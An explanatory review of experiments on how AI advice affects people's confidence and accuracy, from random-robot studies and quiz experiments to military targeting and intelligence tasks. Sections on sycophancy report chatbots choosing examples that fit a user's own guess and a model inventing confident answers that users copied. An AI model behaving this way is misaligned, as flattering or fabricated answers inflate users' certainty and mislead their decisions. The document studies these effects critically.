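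The online figure of 41.3% for accuracy after disagreement is harder to believe. With 65.0% of first answers right and a 67.3% switching rate, it should have been about 45% if people were equally likely to switch from right and wrong answers. It should have been higher if they switched from wrong answers more often, as Holbrook and colleagues report for this experiment too. Their regression implies about 52%. Either one of the published numbers is wrong or they don't all describe the same trials. Depending on which figure for accuracy after disagreement is right, accuracy over all online trials fell from 65% to between 53% and 58%.

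Accuracy fell in both experiments under any of these readings, while average confidence rose.

### How much should agreement be worth?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the change in confidence that a second opinion justifies. Suppose there are two possible answers and the adviser's errors are unrelated to the participant's. If $p$ is the probability that her first answer is right and $q$ is the adviser's accuracy, then

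$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}$$

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

The calculation is easier in odds. If an adviser's accuracy is $q$, agreement multiplies the odds that a participant is right by $q/(1-q)$, and disagreement divides them by the same number. For an adviser with 80% accuracy, that number is 4. A participant who is 70% sure starts with odds of 7 to 3, which become 28 to 3 (about 90%) after agreement and 7 to 12 (about 37%) after disagreement, as in the earlier example of the officer and her AI.

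| Adviser's accuracy | Her first answer after agreement | Her first answer after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 78% | 61% |
| 70% | 84% | 50% |
| 80% | 90% | 37% |

For a random adviser the multiplier is 1, so neither agreement nor disagreement should change a person's confidence. This makes the experiments well suited to isolating confidence inflation. With a useful adviser, a researcher would have to work out how much of a 16-point rise the advice justified, but here it justified none. Random advice is also a cleaner test than consistently wrong advice, such as false answers to factual questions, because it is not evidence for or against any answer.

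*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested an informative AI, and participants learned that it had been right about 76% of the time. Seeing its answers raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61. Confidence rose to 3.81 only after they read the AI's explanations, which didn't improve accuracy further. The study was small (its test statistics imply 27 participants), but its result is nearly the opposite of Holbrook's, whose participants became surer without becoming more accurate.

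Holbrook's 0-to-100 scale does not allow a direct test of overconfidence. It ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so someone guessing between two answers might reasonably choose 0 despite a 50% chance of being right. If the ratings are read as percentages, the students began underconfident, at 55% sure and 72% right. Agreement raised their confidence to about 71%, close to their accuracy. This was still confidence inflation, because the robot's agreement gave them no reason to be more confident, and the same increase would have made a well-calibrated person overconfident.

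The results look worse for discrimination. The accuracy column below is calculated from the laboratory results, assuming that first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then agreed. Because the advice was random, this should be true on average.

| Laboratory trials | Share of trials | Final confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot agreed, answer kept | 49% | about 71 | about 72% |
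| Robot disagreed, answer kept | 21% | about 56 | about 81% |
| Robot disagreed, answer switched | 29% | about 48 | about 34% |

Students who kept their answers after the robot disagreed were right most often, yet they were much less sure than students who had heard it agree. They had started out surer, at 66, but the robot's random disagreement lowered their confidence. Its random agreement raised confidence in other cases. A commander who used these confidence ratings to decide which identifications to recheck would have started with some of those most likely to be right.

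### When the advice only conflicts

AI advice does not always make people surer. Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School tested the effect of AI advice that conflicts with a person's own judgement, in a 440-person experiment published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. Salvador (2026) describes the procedure in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*. Each participant had a short conversation with another player, decided how much money to give that player, and predicted how much the other had given in return. Participants then rated their confidence, saw what looked like an AI's estimate, and made a final prediction.

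The researchers scripted the estimate to be above or below each participant's first prediction. Confidence was lower after the advice, and it fell most among people who rejected it. That matches Holbrook's results after disagreement, where people who kept their answers lost 8 or 9 points of confidence and people who switched lost almost nothing or gained a little.

The script contained no information about the other player, so the lost confidence was as unjustified as the confidence Holbrook's participants gained from agreement. Salvador notes that every group received advice, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from being asked again. The AI also never agreed with anyone in this experiment, so the two sets of results are compatible, and an AI's net effect on someone's certainty depends heavily on how often it agrees with them.

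It may not matter much that the adviser is an AI, though Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison. In *Perceptual judgments are resistant to the advisor's perceived level of trustworthiness*, participants received advice from computer-generated human faces. Their confidence depended on whether the advice matched their own view, but not on whether the face looked trustworthy.

### A chatbot that mostly agrees

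Holbrook's robot objected half the time, but chatbots based on large language models often favour what the user already believes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, tested its effect on 557 people with a number puzzle.

Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these sequences.

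| How the chatbot chose its examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

"Random" means something different in this puzzle than in Holbrook's experiments, where the robot's verdicts had no connection to the truth. The puzzle's random sequences all obeyed the true rule, and they were useful evidence because the chatbot chose them without regard to the participant's guess. People who saw them found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot, and also lost most of their confidence.

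The sequences that fitted people's guesses also obeyed the true rule, which makes the effect hard to notice. Suppose a participant guesses "consecutive even numbers" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. Among even numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit her guess, while 125,000 fit the rule "any three even numbers". If she believes the chatbot picked its example at random from those that obey the true rule, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under her guess as under the broader rule, so she should become almost certain of her guess. But the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because of her guess, so the example is not evidence for it.

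Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, $d_0$ the evidence a person starts with, and $d_1$ an example that the chatbot generates from her own current hypothesis. Averaged over the hypotheses people might bring and the examples they might get,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\right] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

On average, a large group of perfectly rational users who trust the examples moves no closer to the truth, yet each user grows steadily surer of the hypothesis she started with. The mistaken belief that the chatbot chose its examples independently is enough to cause this, even without wishful thinking.

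The evidence is stronger for confidence than for discovery. Whether the examples fitted or contradicted people's guesses made a large difference to their confidence, but the difference in how many found the rule (8.4% versus 14.1%) was not statistically significant. The random group's results are also less certain because 16.1% gave no final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose examples fitted their guesses. No group worked without a chatbot, so the 5.4-point rise with the ordinary chatbot could partly reflect spending longer on the puzzle.

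Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* cites the study as a reason to worry about the Pentagon's rapid adoption of chatbots. The study used a five-minute number puzzle, which is very different from intelligence work. But an analyst who types in her suspicion and asks for supporting reports is, like the study's participants, collecting evidence selected according to her own hypothesis, and she could easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

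### Were people wrong to trust the robot?

A serious objection to calling Holbrook's result overtrust is that people normally assume an adviser knows something, or nobody would have provided one. The researchers introduced the robot as a partner with its own independent assessment. The robot said it could process images of this kind, turned towards them as if watching, and agreed with the participant in a practice trial. It also said that it could make mistakes and that the decision was the participant's. But nothing in the warning indicated that the robot was guessing, since even an adviser with 95% accuracy makes mistakes.

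Online participants believed the robot was good at the task. On a five-point scale, where 3 meant "fair" and 4 "good", they rated its ability 3.78 and their own 2.85. Those who rated it higher relative to themselves switched more often and, when it agreed with them, gained more confidence. Given that belief, much of what they did was consistent with Bayes' rule.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) turn this kind of objection into a standard in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can blame a poor decision on bias only if participants had the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the best answer. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met the standard in at least one condition. Holbrook's experiments would not meet it either, because participants didn't know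 the robot's accuracy or their own.

Participants could not reliably have told that the robot was guessing from how often it disagreed with them, although Holbrook and colleagues suggest that they might have. A robot with 80% accuracy would agree with a student who is right 72% of the time in about 7.6 trials out of 12, and the random robot agreed in 6. Six agreements are only about one and a half times as likely from a guessing robot as from one with 80% accuracy, which is far too small a difference to tell them apart, even for a student who knew her own accuracy.

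The students' trust in the robot was not excessive either. If their ratings are read as probabilities, a rise from 55 to 71 after agreement matches Bayes' rule for an adviser that is right about two-thirds of the time. Students who switched to the robot's answer were more cautious. They started near 49 for their own answer, so by the same rule they should have ended about 67% sure of the robot's, but they reported 48. The students' more harmful mistake may have been to underrate themselves. If they had known that they were right 72% of the time, they would have had reason to keep most of their answers even against a robot with two-thirds accuracy.

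The objection therefore excuses most of what the participants did, but the result is no less worrying for anyone deploying a decision aid, because the participants' reasonable assumption made a useless robot harmful. A warning officer would have similar grounds to assume that her system works, and perhaps just as little feedback on real threats. People who get little feedback seem to judge advisers partly by whether the advisers agree with them. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018), participants who got no feedback reported more trust in advisers that agreed with them more often, and their trust showed no effect of the advisers' accuracy.

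Knowing how reliable an AI is can help people avoid being misled by it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants tried to spot lies in game show transcripts with an AI's help. When they relied on a poor AI without knowing its quality, they did worse than they would have alone, but this loss disappeared once they learned how good the AI was. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic became convinced of falsehoods much less often than those who didn't, but some still did.

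Even people with full information may rely too little on advice. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge the direction of moving dots with help from seven artificial advisers. Participants saw the correct answer after every trial, and in one of the two experiments they also received descriptions of their own and each adviser's performance. They adjusted to the different advisers and generally became more accurate. But they gave their own judgement too much weight compared with a Bayesian benchmark, and they fell furthest short of the accuracy they could have reached when working with the best advisers.

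## Does AI advice make soldiers and analysts surer of strike and escalation choices?

Military personnel have reacted to AI advice differently from the students and online volunteers who followed Holbrook's guessing robot. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from an AI than when it came from people, and German soldiers with an AI tool wrote better assessments without reporting more confidence in their evidence. These results make it less likely that soldiers simply defer to machines. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI advice makes soldiers surer, because most of the researchers reported people's choices but not how sure they were.

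### Strikes recommended by an AI

*Black Box Warfare* (Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, published online July 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve simulated strikes. The target intelligence came from either human analysts or the researchers' close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. A University of Haifa description of the project from its planning stage, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open which source the personnel would defer to more.

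*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, meaning incidental harm to civilians. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, though he cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

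*Black Box Warfare* compares AI advice with human advice, which Tao's nuclear simulation did not do, and its result goes against the idea that soldiers find machines especially persuasive. But this comparison shows only which source people rely on more, not whether they rely on AI too much. Suppose officers review 100 recommended strikes, of which 50 deserve approval, and they approve 80 when the advice comes from a human and 70 when it comes from an AI. They rely more on the human advice, but they still approve at least 20 AI-recommended strikes that they should have refused.

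"Aversion" may also be the wrong word. If the officers correctly believed that the AI made more mistakes than human analysts, approving fewer of its strikes would be good judgement. Nobody can tell whether it was good judgement or algorithm aversion without knowing how accurate the AI was.

The larger gap at high collateral damage could arise because officers demand more certainty when civilians are at risk, even if they distrust the AI no more than before. An officer might be 85% sure of a target that a human analyst identified and 80% sure of one that the AI identified. If few civilians are nearby, she may require only 60% certainty to approve a strike, so she approves both. If many are nearby, she may require 82% and approve only the analyst's target, though her confidence in each identification is the same.

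### Approval is not certainty

An officer can also become surer while approving fewer strikes. She might be 55% sure that she should approve a strike, then learn that an AI picked the target and become 90% sure that she should refuse. An approval rate would include her refusal but not her increased confidence.

*Black Box Warfare* apparently also measured decision certainty. In a comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the paper, a reader cites the paper's tables and links decision certainty to technological literacy. That link would show which personnel were surer of their decisions, but not whether the AI made them surer. To show that, the researchers would have to compare certainty between people who received AI intelligence and people who received human intelligence, separately for those who approved the strike and those who refused it.

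Even if AI advice clearly made people more certain, that would not show overconfidence, because a strike decision often has no single correct answer. Shereshevsky explains that the law of war forbids civilian harm that is excessive relative to the expected military advantage, but leaves commanders broad discretion in weighing the two. It also permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them. Two officers can therefore agree on every fact about a target and lawfully make opposite choices. Their feelings may also affect what they choose. According to the same reader's summary, approval was higher among personnel who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, and also among men and political conservatives.

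Researchers could still score officers' confidence in the facts behind the decision, such as whether the man in the building is an enemy commander. If they separately asked officers whether they would strike, they would also learn how certain each officer must be before accepting a given risk to civilians.

### What did the extra detail do?

According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, "explainable AI" features, which show users some of the reasons behind a recommendation, reduced aversion and made evaluations more thoughtful. The reader's summary describes these features as three points of source data in the second experiment's scenarios. If this detail varied only between the two experiments, not within them, other differences, such as who took part, could explain part of its apparent effect.

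The detail could have closed the gap either by leading personnel to approve more of the AI's strikes or by leading them to look harder at the human analysts' strikes and approve fewer. A commander who wants soldiers to use a reliable system would welcome the first change, while someone worried about civilian deaths might prefer the second.

It also matters whether the source data helped officers tell good targets from bad ones. An intercepted phone call that places a commander in a building gives an officer good reason to be surer. But a few lines of plausible detail might make people surer without making them more accurate, as the AI's explanations did in the small experiment described earlier. Researchers could test the targeting display by attaching equally detailed reasons to correct and incorrect identifications. If approval rose just as much for the incorrect ones, the explanations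 would be making officers more willing to strike but no better at choosing targets.

### Twenty seconds per target

The finding of aversion is hard to reconcile with reports from Gaza. Another commenter on Schneier on Security quotes the paper's own description of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The commenter wonders whether the personnel in the experiments acted differently because researchers were studying them.

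AI advice may make soldiers and analysts surer of their choices, but workload may better explain brief target reviews. Reviewing 37,000 targets for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it takes more than 6,000 hours. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process finds a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI might produce fifty in a day. Participants in experiments don't face such a queue, so they have time to be wary.

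Fast approval also isn't proof of confidence. An operator may approve a target in 20 seconds because she is sure of it, or because her superiors expect a certain number of approvals by the evening. In the first case, she would need better calibration, and showing her the system's uncertainty might help. In the second, she may already doubt the system, and more information about its errors would not give her time to act on her doubts.

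### Cadets who shot at people holding cameras

Decisions to shoot are easier to score when the rules of engagement determine the right answer. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and controlled a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each clip, an unknown person appeared near friendly soldiers, holding a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. The cadets were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

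Some clips had labels imitating the output of object-recognition software. The labels were wrong in some of these clips, and the cadets knew that they could be. Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels made a statistically significant difference to how often cadets decided correctly.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to ignore the AI. That is a reasonable guess, but they infer it from how little the labels affected the cadets' decisions, and their published results cover only those decisions. A label that agreed with the cadets could have made them surer without changing whether they fired.

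If the cadets were confident, their accuracy often did not justify it. The published regression estimates imply the following rates of correct decisions in the clips with a rifle or a camera, when the other variables are held at their averages.

| Picture quality | Person held a rifle | Person held a camera |
|---|---|---|
| Higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| Lower resolution | 82% | 14% |

Cadets shot at the person with the camera in roughly 70% to 85% of these clips. A correct label could have helped most here, because cadets already decided correctly at least 87% of the time in the clips with a gun or a phone. The errors are so common that the cadets may have understood the rule differently from the researchers. They knew the area was hostile, and some may have treated a stranger's approach as a sign of hostile intent regardless of what the stranger was carrying. If so, a label reading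 "camera" would not have changed those cadets' decisions, because they had already recognized the camera.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit. In the sharper camera clips, cadets given correct labels made the correct decision an average of 29% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 38%. An improvement of nine percentage points would matter a great deal to the people using the cameras. The cadets probably didn't follow the labels blindly, but the labels could have helped a little or done some harm.

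### Better assessments from the same articles

Intelligence analysts usually have to make sense of many reports instead of judging one target. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 29 German soldiers 50 news articles about the poison gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas" but were unrelated to the attack.

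The researchers randomly assigned 14 soldiers to use an AI tool called deepCOM, which answered questions in full sentences with references, summarised articles, and highlighted names, places and dates. The other 15 used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer questions about the attack and the American missile strike that followed, citing a source for each answer. They then had five minutes to judge how likely various statements were, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" (below 10%) to "highly likely" (above 90%), and rate their confidence as low, moderate or high.

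Seven experienced military analysts did the same work without the AI tool or a time limit, taking almost four hours on average. Their answers served as the standard.

| | With AI | Without AI | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 1.1 | 0.007 |
| Distance from experts' probabilities | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.7 | 0.047 |
| Distance from experts' confidence | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 0.639 |

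Smaller distances mean closer agreement with the experts. The effect sizes, calculated from the published averages and spreads, give the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The improvement in scores is large. The improvement in probability estimates is less certain because its p-value is just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and only two of the six groups of statements showed a significant difference when Nitzl and colleagues tested them separately.

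The tool helped most with questions that had short factual answers, such as who controlled the town. It made no clear difference on questions that called for a longer argument. It also answered two trick questions wrongly. One was which other nations had taken part in the American strike, and the correct answer was "none". Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds some passage that looks like an answer. But the soldiers didn't always accept the tool's wrong answers. The AI group scored higher than the control group on every question except one, so it must have done better on at least one of the trick questions.

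### Confidence in the evidence

Nitzl and colleagues expected better analysis to increase confidence but found no sign that it did. They suspect that time pressure left both groups feeling they had missed something. The experts, who could take as long as they wanted, gave higher confidence ratings than the soldiers for every statement, averaging 2.38 on the three-point scale compared with 2.02.

But these ratings are different from decision confidence. The soldiers rated their confidence in their own judgements "given the quality of the information available", using a scale from NATO's intelligence doctrine. A rating of "high" meant good information from several kinds of collection, and "low" meant fragmentary or dubious information. The doctrine separates this rating from probability because one can be high when the other isn't. An analyst with excellent sources inside a government might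 report, with high confidence, an even chance of an attack, because she knows that the leader hasn't decided. Another analyst, relying on one unreliable informant who insists that an attack is coming, might judge an attack likely but rate her confidence as low.

A soldier who applied the NATO definitions strictly had little reason to be more confident with the AI. Both groups had the same 50 articles, and a better search tool doesn't make a news report more reliable or add a satellite image to confirm it. The tool may only have helped the soldiers find the good articles sooner. The unchanged ratings could therefore reflect sound training rather than the lack of a psychological effect.

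The statistics also support the conclusion only indirectly. The published comparison measures how far each group's confidence ratings were from the experts', and two groups can be equally far away even if one is more confident. If the experts average 2.5, for example, ratings of 2 and 3 are both half a point away. Since the experts were generally more confident than the soldiers, this probably didn't hide a large rise in confidence, but it could have hidden a small one. With groups of 14 and 15, an experiment is likely to detect a difference only if it is about as large as the one in the question scores.

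The probability estimates are better evidence about certainty. One statement was that the gas at Khan Shaykhun was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts and most of the soldiers with the AI called this "highly unlikely". The control group's average answer was only "unlikely", which covers probabilities from 10% to 40%. On this statement, the soldiers with the AI were surer than the control group, in the direction that experienced analysts thought the evidence supported. This looks like the good kind of increase in certainty, which comes from finding better evidence.

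How close soldiers came to the experts' views measures agreement, not calibration. Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike for the gas, while Syria, Russia and Iran claimed that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of it. The experts formed their views from the same 50 articles as the soldiers, so if those articles were misleading on some point, a soldier could come closer to the experts by sharing their mistake.

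### Escalation with an AI weapon

Escalation choices are even further from having a known right answer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a war game with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams played American officials advising the president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between a US aircraft carrier group and a large number of Chinese militia boats. They first recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's stated accuracy (high or low) and its crew's level of training (high or low).

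In the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation, and it had misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese militia. The teams then had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

China's posture affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The game is a weak test of whether people ignore information about an AI's reliability, because it had so few teams. If they were divided evenly, about 24 had the accurate weapon and 24 the inaccurate one. The accuracy would then have had to change the share of teams choosing a particular action by about 40 percentage points for the researchers to have a good chance of detecting it.

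The AI in this game was also a tool rather than an adviser, and it gave the teams no warning, threat estimate or recommendation. Lamparth and colleagues recorded which actions the teams chose, and they designed the game so that no action, including doing nothing, was best. Their results therefore don't measure how certain the teams were or how accurate their judgments were.

Teams that acted aggressively in the first move did so again in the second about 94% of the time, compared with 65% for teams that had begun with de-escalation. This pattern does not necessarily mean that the aggressive teams grew more certain. They might have stuck to their first judgement despite the misfire, but a team of hawkish players would also choose aggressive actions twice, even if every member had serious doubts both times. Lamparth and colleagues expected this kind of consistency from human players.

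The researchers could have used the game to measure certainty, because they decided whether China was trying to escalate. They could have given the teams ambiguous reports about its intentions, added an AI's assessment for half of them, and asked each player how sure they were before revealing the answer.

Lamparth and colleagues also had three OpenAI language models, all now superseded, play the game by writing out discussions among six imaginary officials. The officials rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they should reach agreement through discussion, and the researchers call the result a "farcical harmony". These simulations don't measure human certainty, but they suggest that a real official who asks an AI to simulate a panel of advisers may see too little disagreement.

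Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that China is preparing to attack, and six advisers tell her it is. If each is right 60% of the time and their errors are unrelated, each opinion multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, and all six raise her estimate to about 92%. If one model wrote all six opinions and they repeat a single judgement, her estimate should rise only to 60%. She would be far too sure if she treated what looked like a full discussion as six independent opinions.

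## Why can confidence rise while accuracy falls?

Most researchers who tested soldiers recorded the soldiers' choices but not their confidence. Researchers who gave civilians quizzes and puzzles often recorded both, and their experiments help explain how advice can make people more confident but less accurate.

There are at least four possible explanations. Suppose a radar operator thinks an aircraft is probably friendly, and her AI wrongly labels it hostile. She may now need less certainty than before to give an answer instead of saying "I don't know". She may adopt the AI's answer in place of her own and be as confident in it as she is in the AI. She may mistake the AI's skill for her own and feel she has become good at identifying aircraft. Or she may take the label's unqualified wording as a sign of certainty, because a human colleague with doubts would have paused or hedged. Several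 of these can happen at once.

### Film questions that the AI got wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, so the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer.

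In the first experiment, participants could ask the live model the questions. It failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in the later experiments participants saw one of three answers that the researchers had recorded from it. In the last experiment, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer.

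| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid for accuracy | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: same, without confidence ratings | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid for accuracy | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
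| 4: answers shown unasked | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid for accuracy | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The "right" columns give the share of all six questions, so a declined question counts as not right.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured confidence only in experiment 2. Among unpaid participants, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. If we read the ratings as percentages, people without AI were about 30% confident and 28% accurate, so their confidence nearly matched their accuracy. People with AI were 76% confident but only 10% accurate, which made them overconfident by 66 percentage points. Payment reduced this gap to 56 points.

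The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports the rise in confidence alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but the two results come from different experiments. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues think asking for a confidence rating may have encouraged people without AI to guess.

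These results show the effect of bad advice, not the average effect of AI. Three newer models, including GPT-5.5, all got the hardest question wrong but often got the others right. People who copied one of those models might well have been more accurate than the group without AI, and answering instead of saying "I don't know" would then have been mostly sensible.

### A lower threshold or higher confidence?

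Whether someone should answer depends on what she stands to gain and lose. If a right answer earns $G$, a wrong answer costs $L$ and declining earns nothing, answering pays on average when her probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

With ten cents on each side, she should answer if she is more than 50% sure.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people would also stop declining to answer if the AI raised their confidence above an unchanged threshold, and the results fit rising confidence better. If only the threshold had fallen, people would have added guesses they were unsure of, so their average confidence would have dropped, and they would have got at least as many questions right as before. Instead, average confidence more than doubled and the share of right answers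 fell by almost two-thirds.

The results for paid participants in experiment 2 also support this. Those with AI were 73.5% sure on average, well above the 50% at which answering pays, so answering was mostly reasonable given what they believed. Those without AI were 37.7% sure on average but declined only 21% of the questions, so at least some of them must have answered when they thought they were more likely to be wrong than right.

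The AI may still have somewhat lowered how sure people needed to be before they answered. A researcher could check whether, among people who are equally sure, say 40%, those with AI answer more often.

### Copying the answer

Participants with AI seem to have copied most of its answers. When advice was available on request, unpaid participants asked for it on about nine questions in ten. Only one of the 18 recorded answers was clearly right (a green turtle). Another correctly gave the football team white uniforms, but with blue trim instead of red. Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the white uniforms counted. The unpaid groups who saw these recorded answers scored between 7% and 11%.

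The people who used the AI would have gotten more answers right without it. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the AI groups should have been able to get about 27% or 28% of answers right on their own. Many of them must have given up a right answer, or never tried to remember one, because the AI offered a wrong one.

Payment made people ask for advice less often, and when the advice appeared without their asking, it raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. The advice was the same with or without payment, so paid participants must have rejected more of it, though Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether they looked anything up. The average paid participant in experiment 4 would still have lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI, compared with about 4 cents without it.

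Copying could also explain the high confidence. Someone who takes an AI's answer without forming her own can only report how reliable she thinks the AI is, so a rating of 76 would mean she expects it to be right about three times in four. Her mistake would be overestimating the AI, much as Holbrook's participants believed their guessing robot was good at its task.

If this explanation is correct, people should be about equally confident whether the AI is right or wrong. The three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) can test this because the AI gave both right and wrong answers. Shaw and Nave call uncritical copying "cognitive surrender".

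The 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people first think it costs ten. Participants with AI could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

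In the first experiment, people consulted the AI on roughly half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they accepted its answer 79.8% of the time. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with AI solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

The 79.8% figure makes the harm look larger than it was. It leaves out the puzzles on which people did not consult the AI, and some who accepted the tempting answer would have given it anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports that users relied on the AI "even when they know it's wrong". Shaw and Nave didn't show that people knew this, and the participants' high confidence suggests they mostly didn't.

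Accuracy did not fall overall because the AI was wrong on only about half the puzzles. The table averages the results for right and wrong advice.

| | Right | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no AI | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| Experiment 1, with AI | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
| Experiment 3, no AI | 52.7% | 77.5% | 24.8 points |
| Experiment 3, with AI | 56.1% | 82.2% | 26.1 points |

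People were already very overconfident without AI, and in experiment 3 the AI hardly changed that, although the figures without AI in that experiment are less certain because each person solved only one puzzle alone. In the small study of an informative AI described earlier, seeing the AI's answers improved accuracy and barely changed confidence. Using AI therefore doesn't always inflate confidence as much as it did in the film experiments.

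The larger problem in experiment 3 was that people's confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice, although they solved 74.4% of the puzzles with right advice and 37.7% with wrong advice. Their confidence was about 82%, so they were overconfident by roughly 8 points when the AI was right and 44 points when it was wrong. One would expect this if their confidence came largely from their general opinion of the AI. Confidence was still related to accuracy, since each ten-point rise went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer when Shaw and Nave controlled for whether the advice was right.

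Some participants in experiment 3 earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. When they consulted the AI and its advice was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so their results can't show which of the two helped.

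### Whose skill do people overrate?

People who use an AI might also come to think they have become more skilled themselves. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. Before and after the test, participants estimated their score with the AI, the score they would get without it, and the score the AI would get alone.

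| Problems solved out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with AI | 15.96 | 16.50 | 12.98 |
| Participant without AI | 11.64 | 11.61 | 9.45 |
| AI alone | 16.54 | 17.74 | 13.65 |

The actual score without AI comes from an earlier sample of 3,543 other people. The AI seems to have helped people solve about 3.5 more problems than that sample did, but they also overestimated their assisted score by about 3.5 problems.

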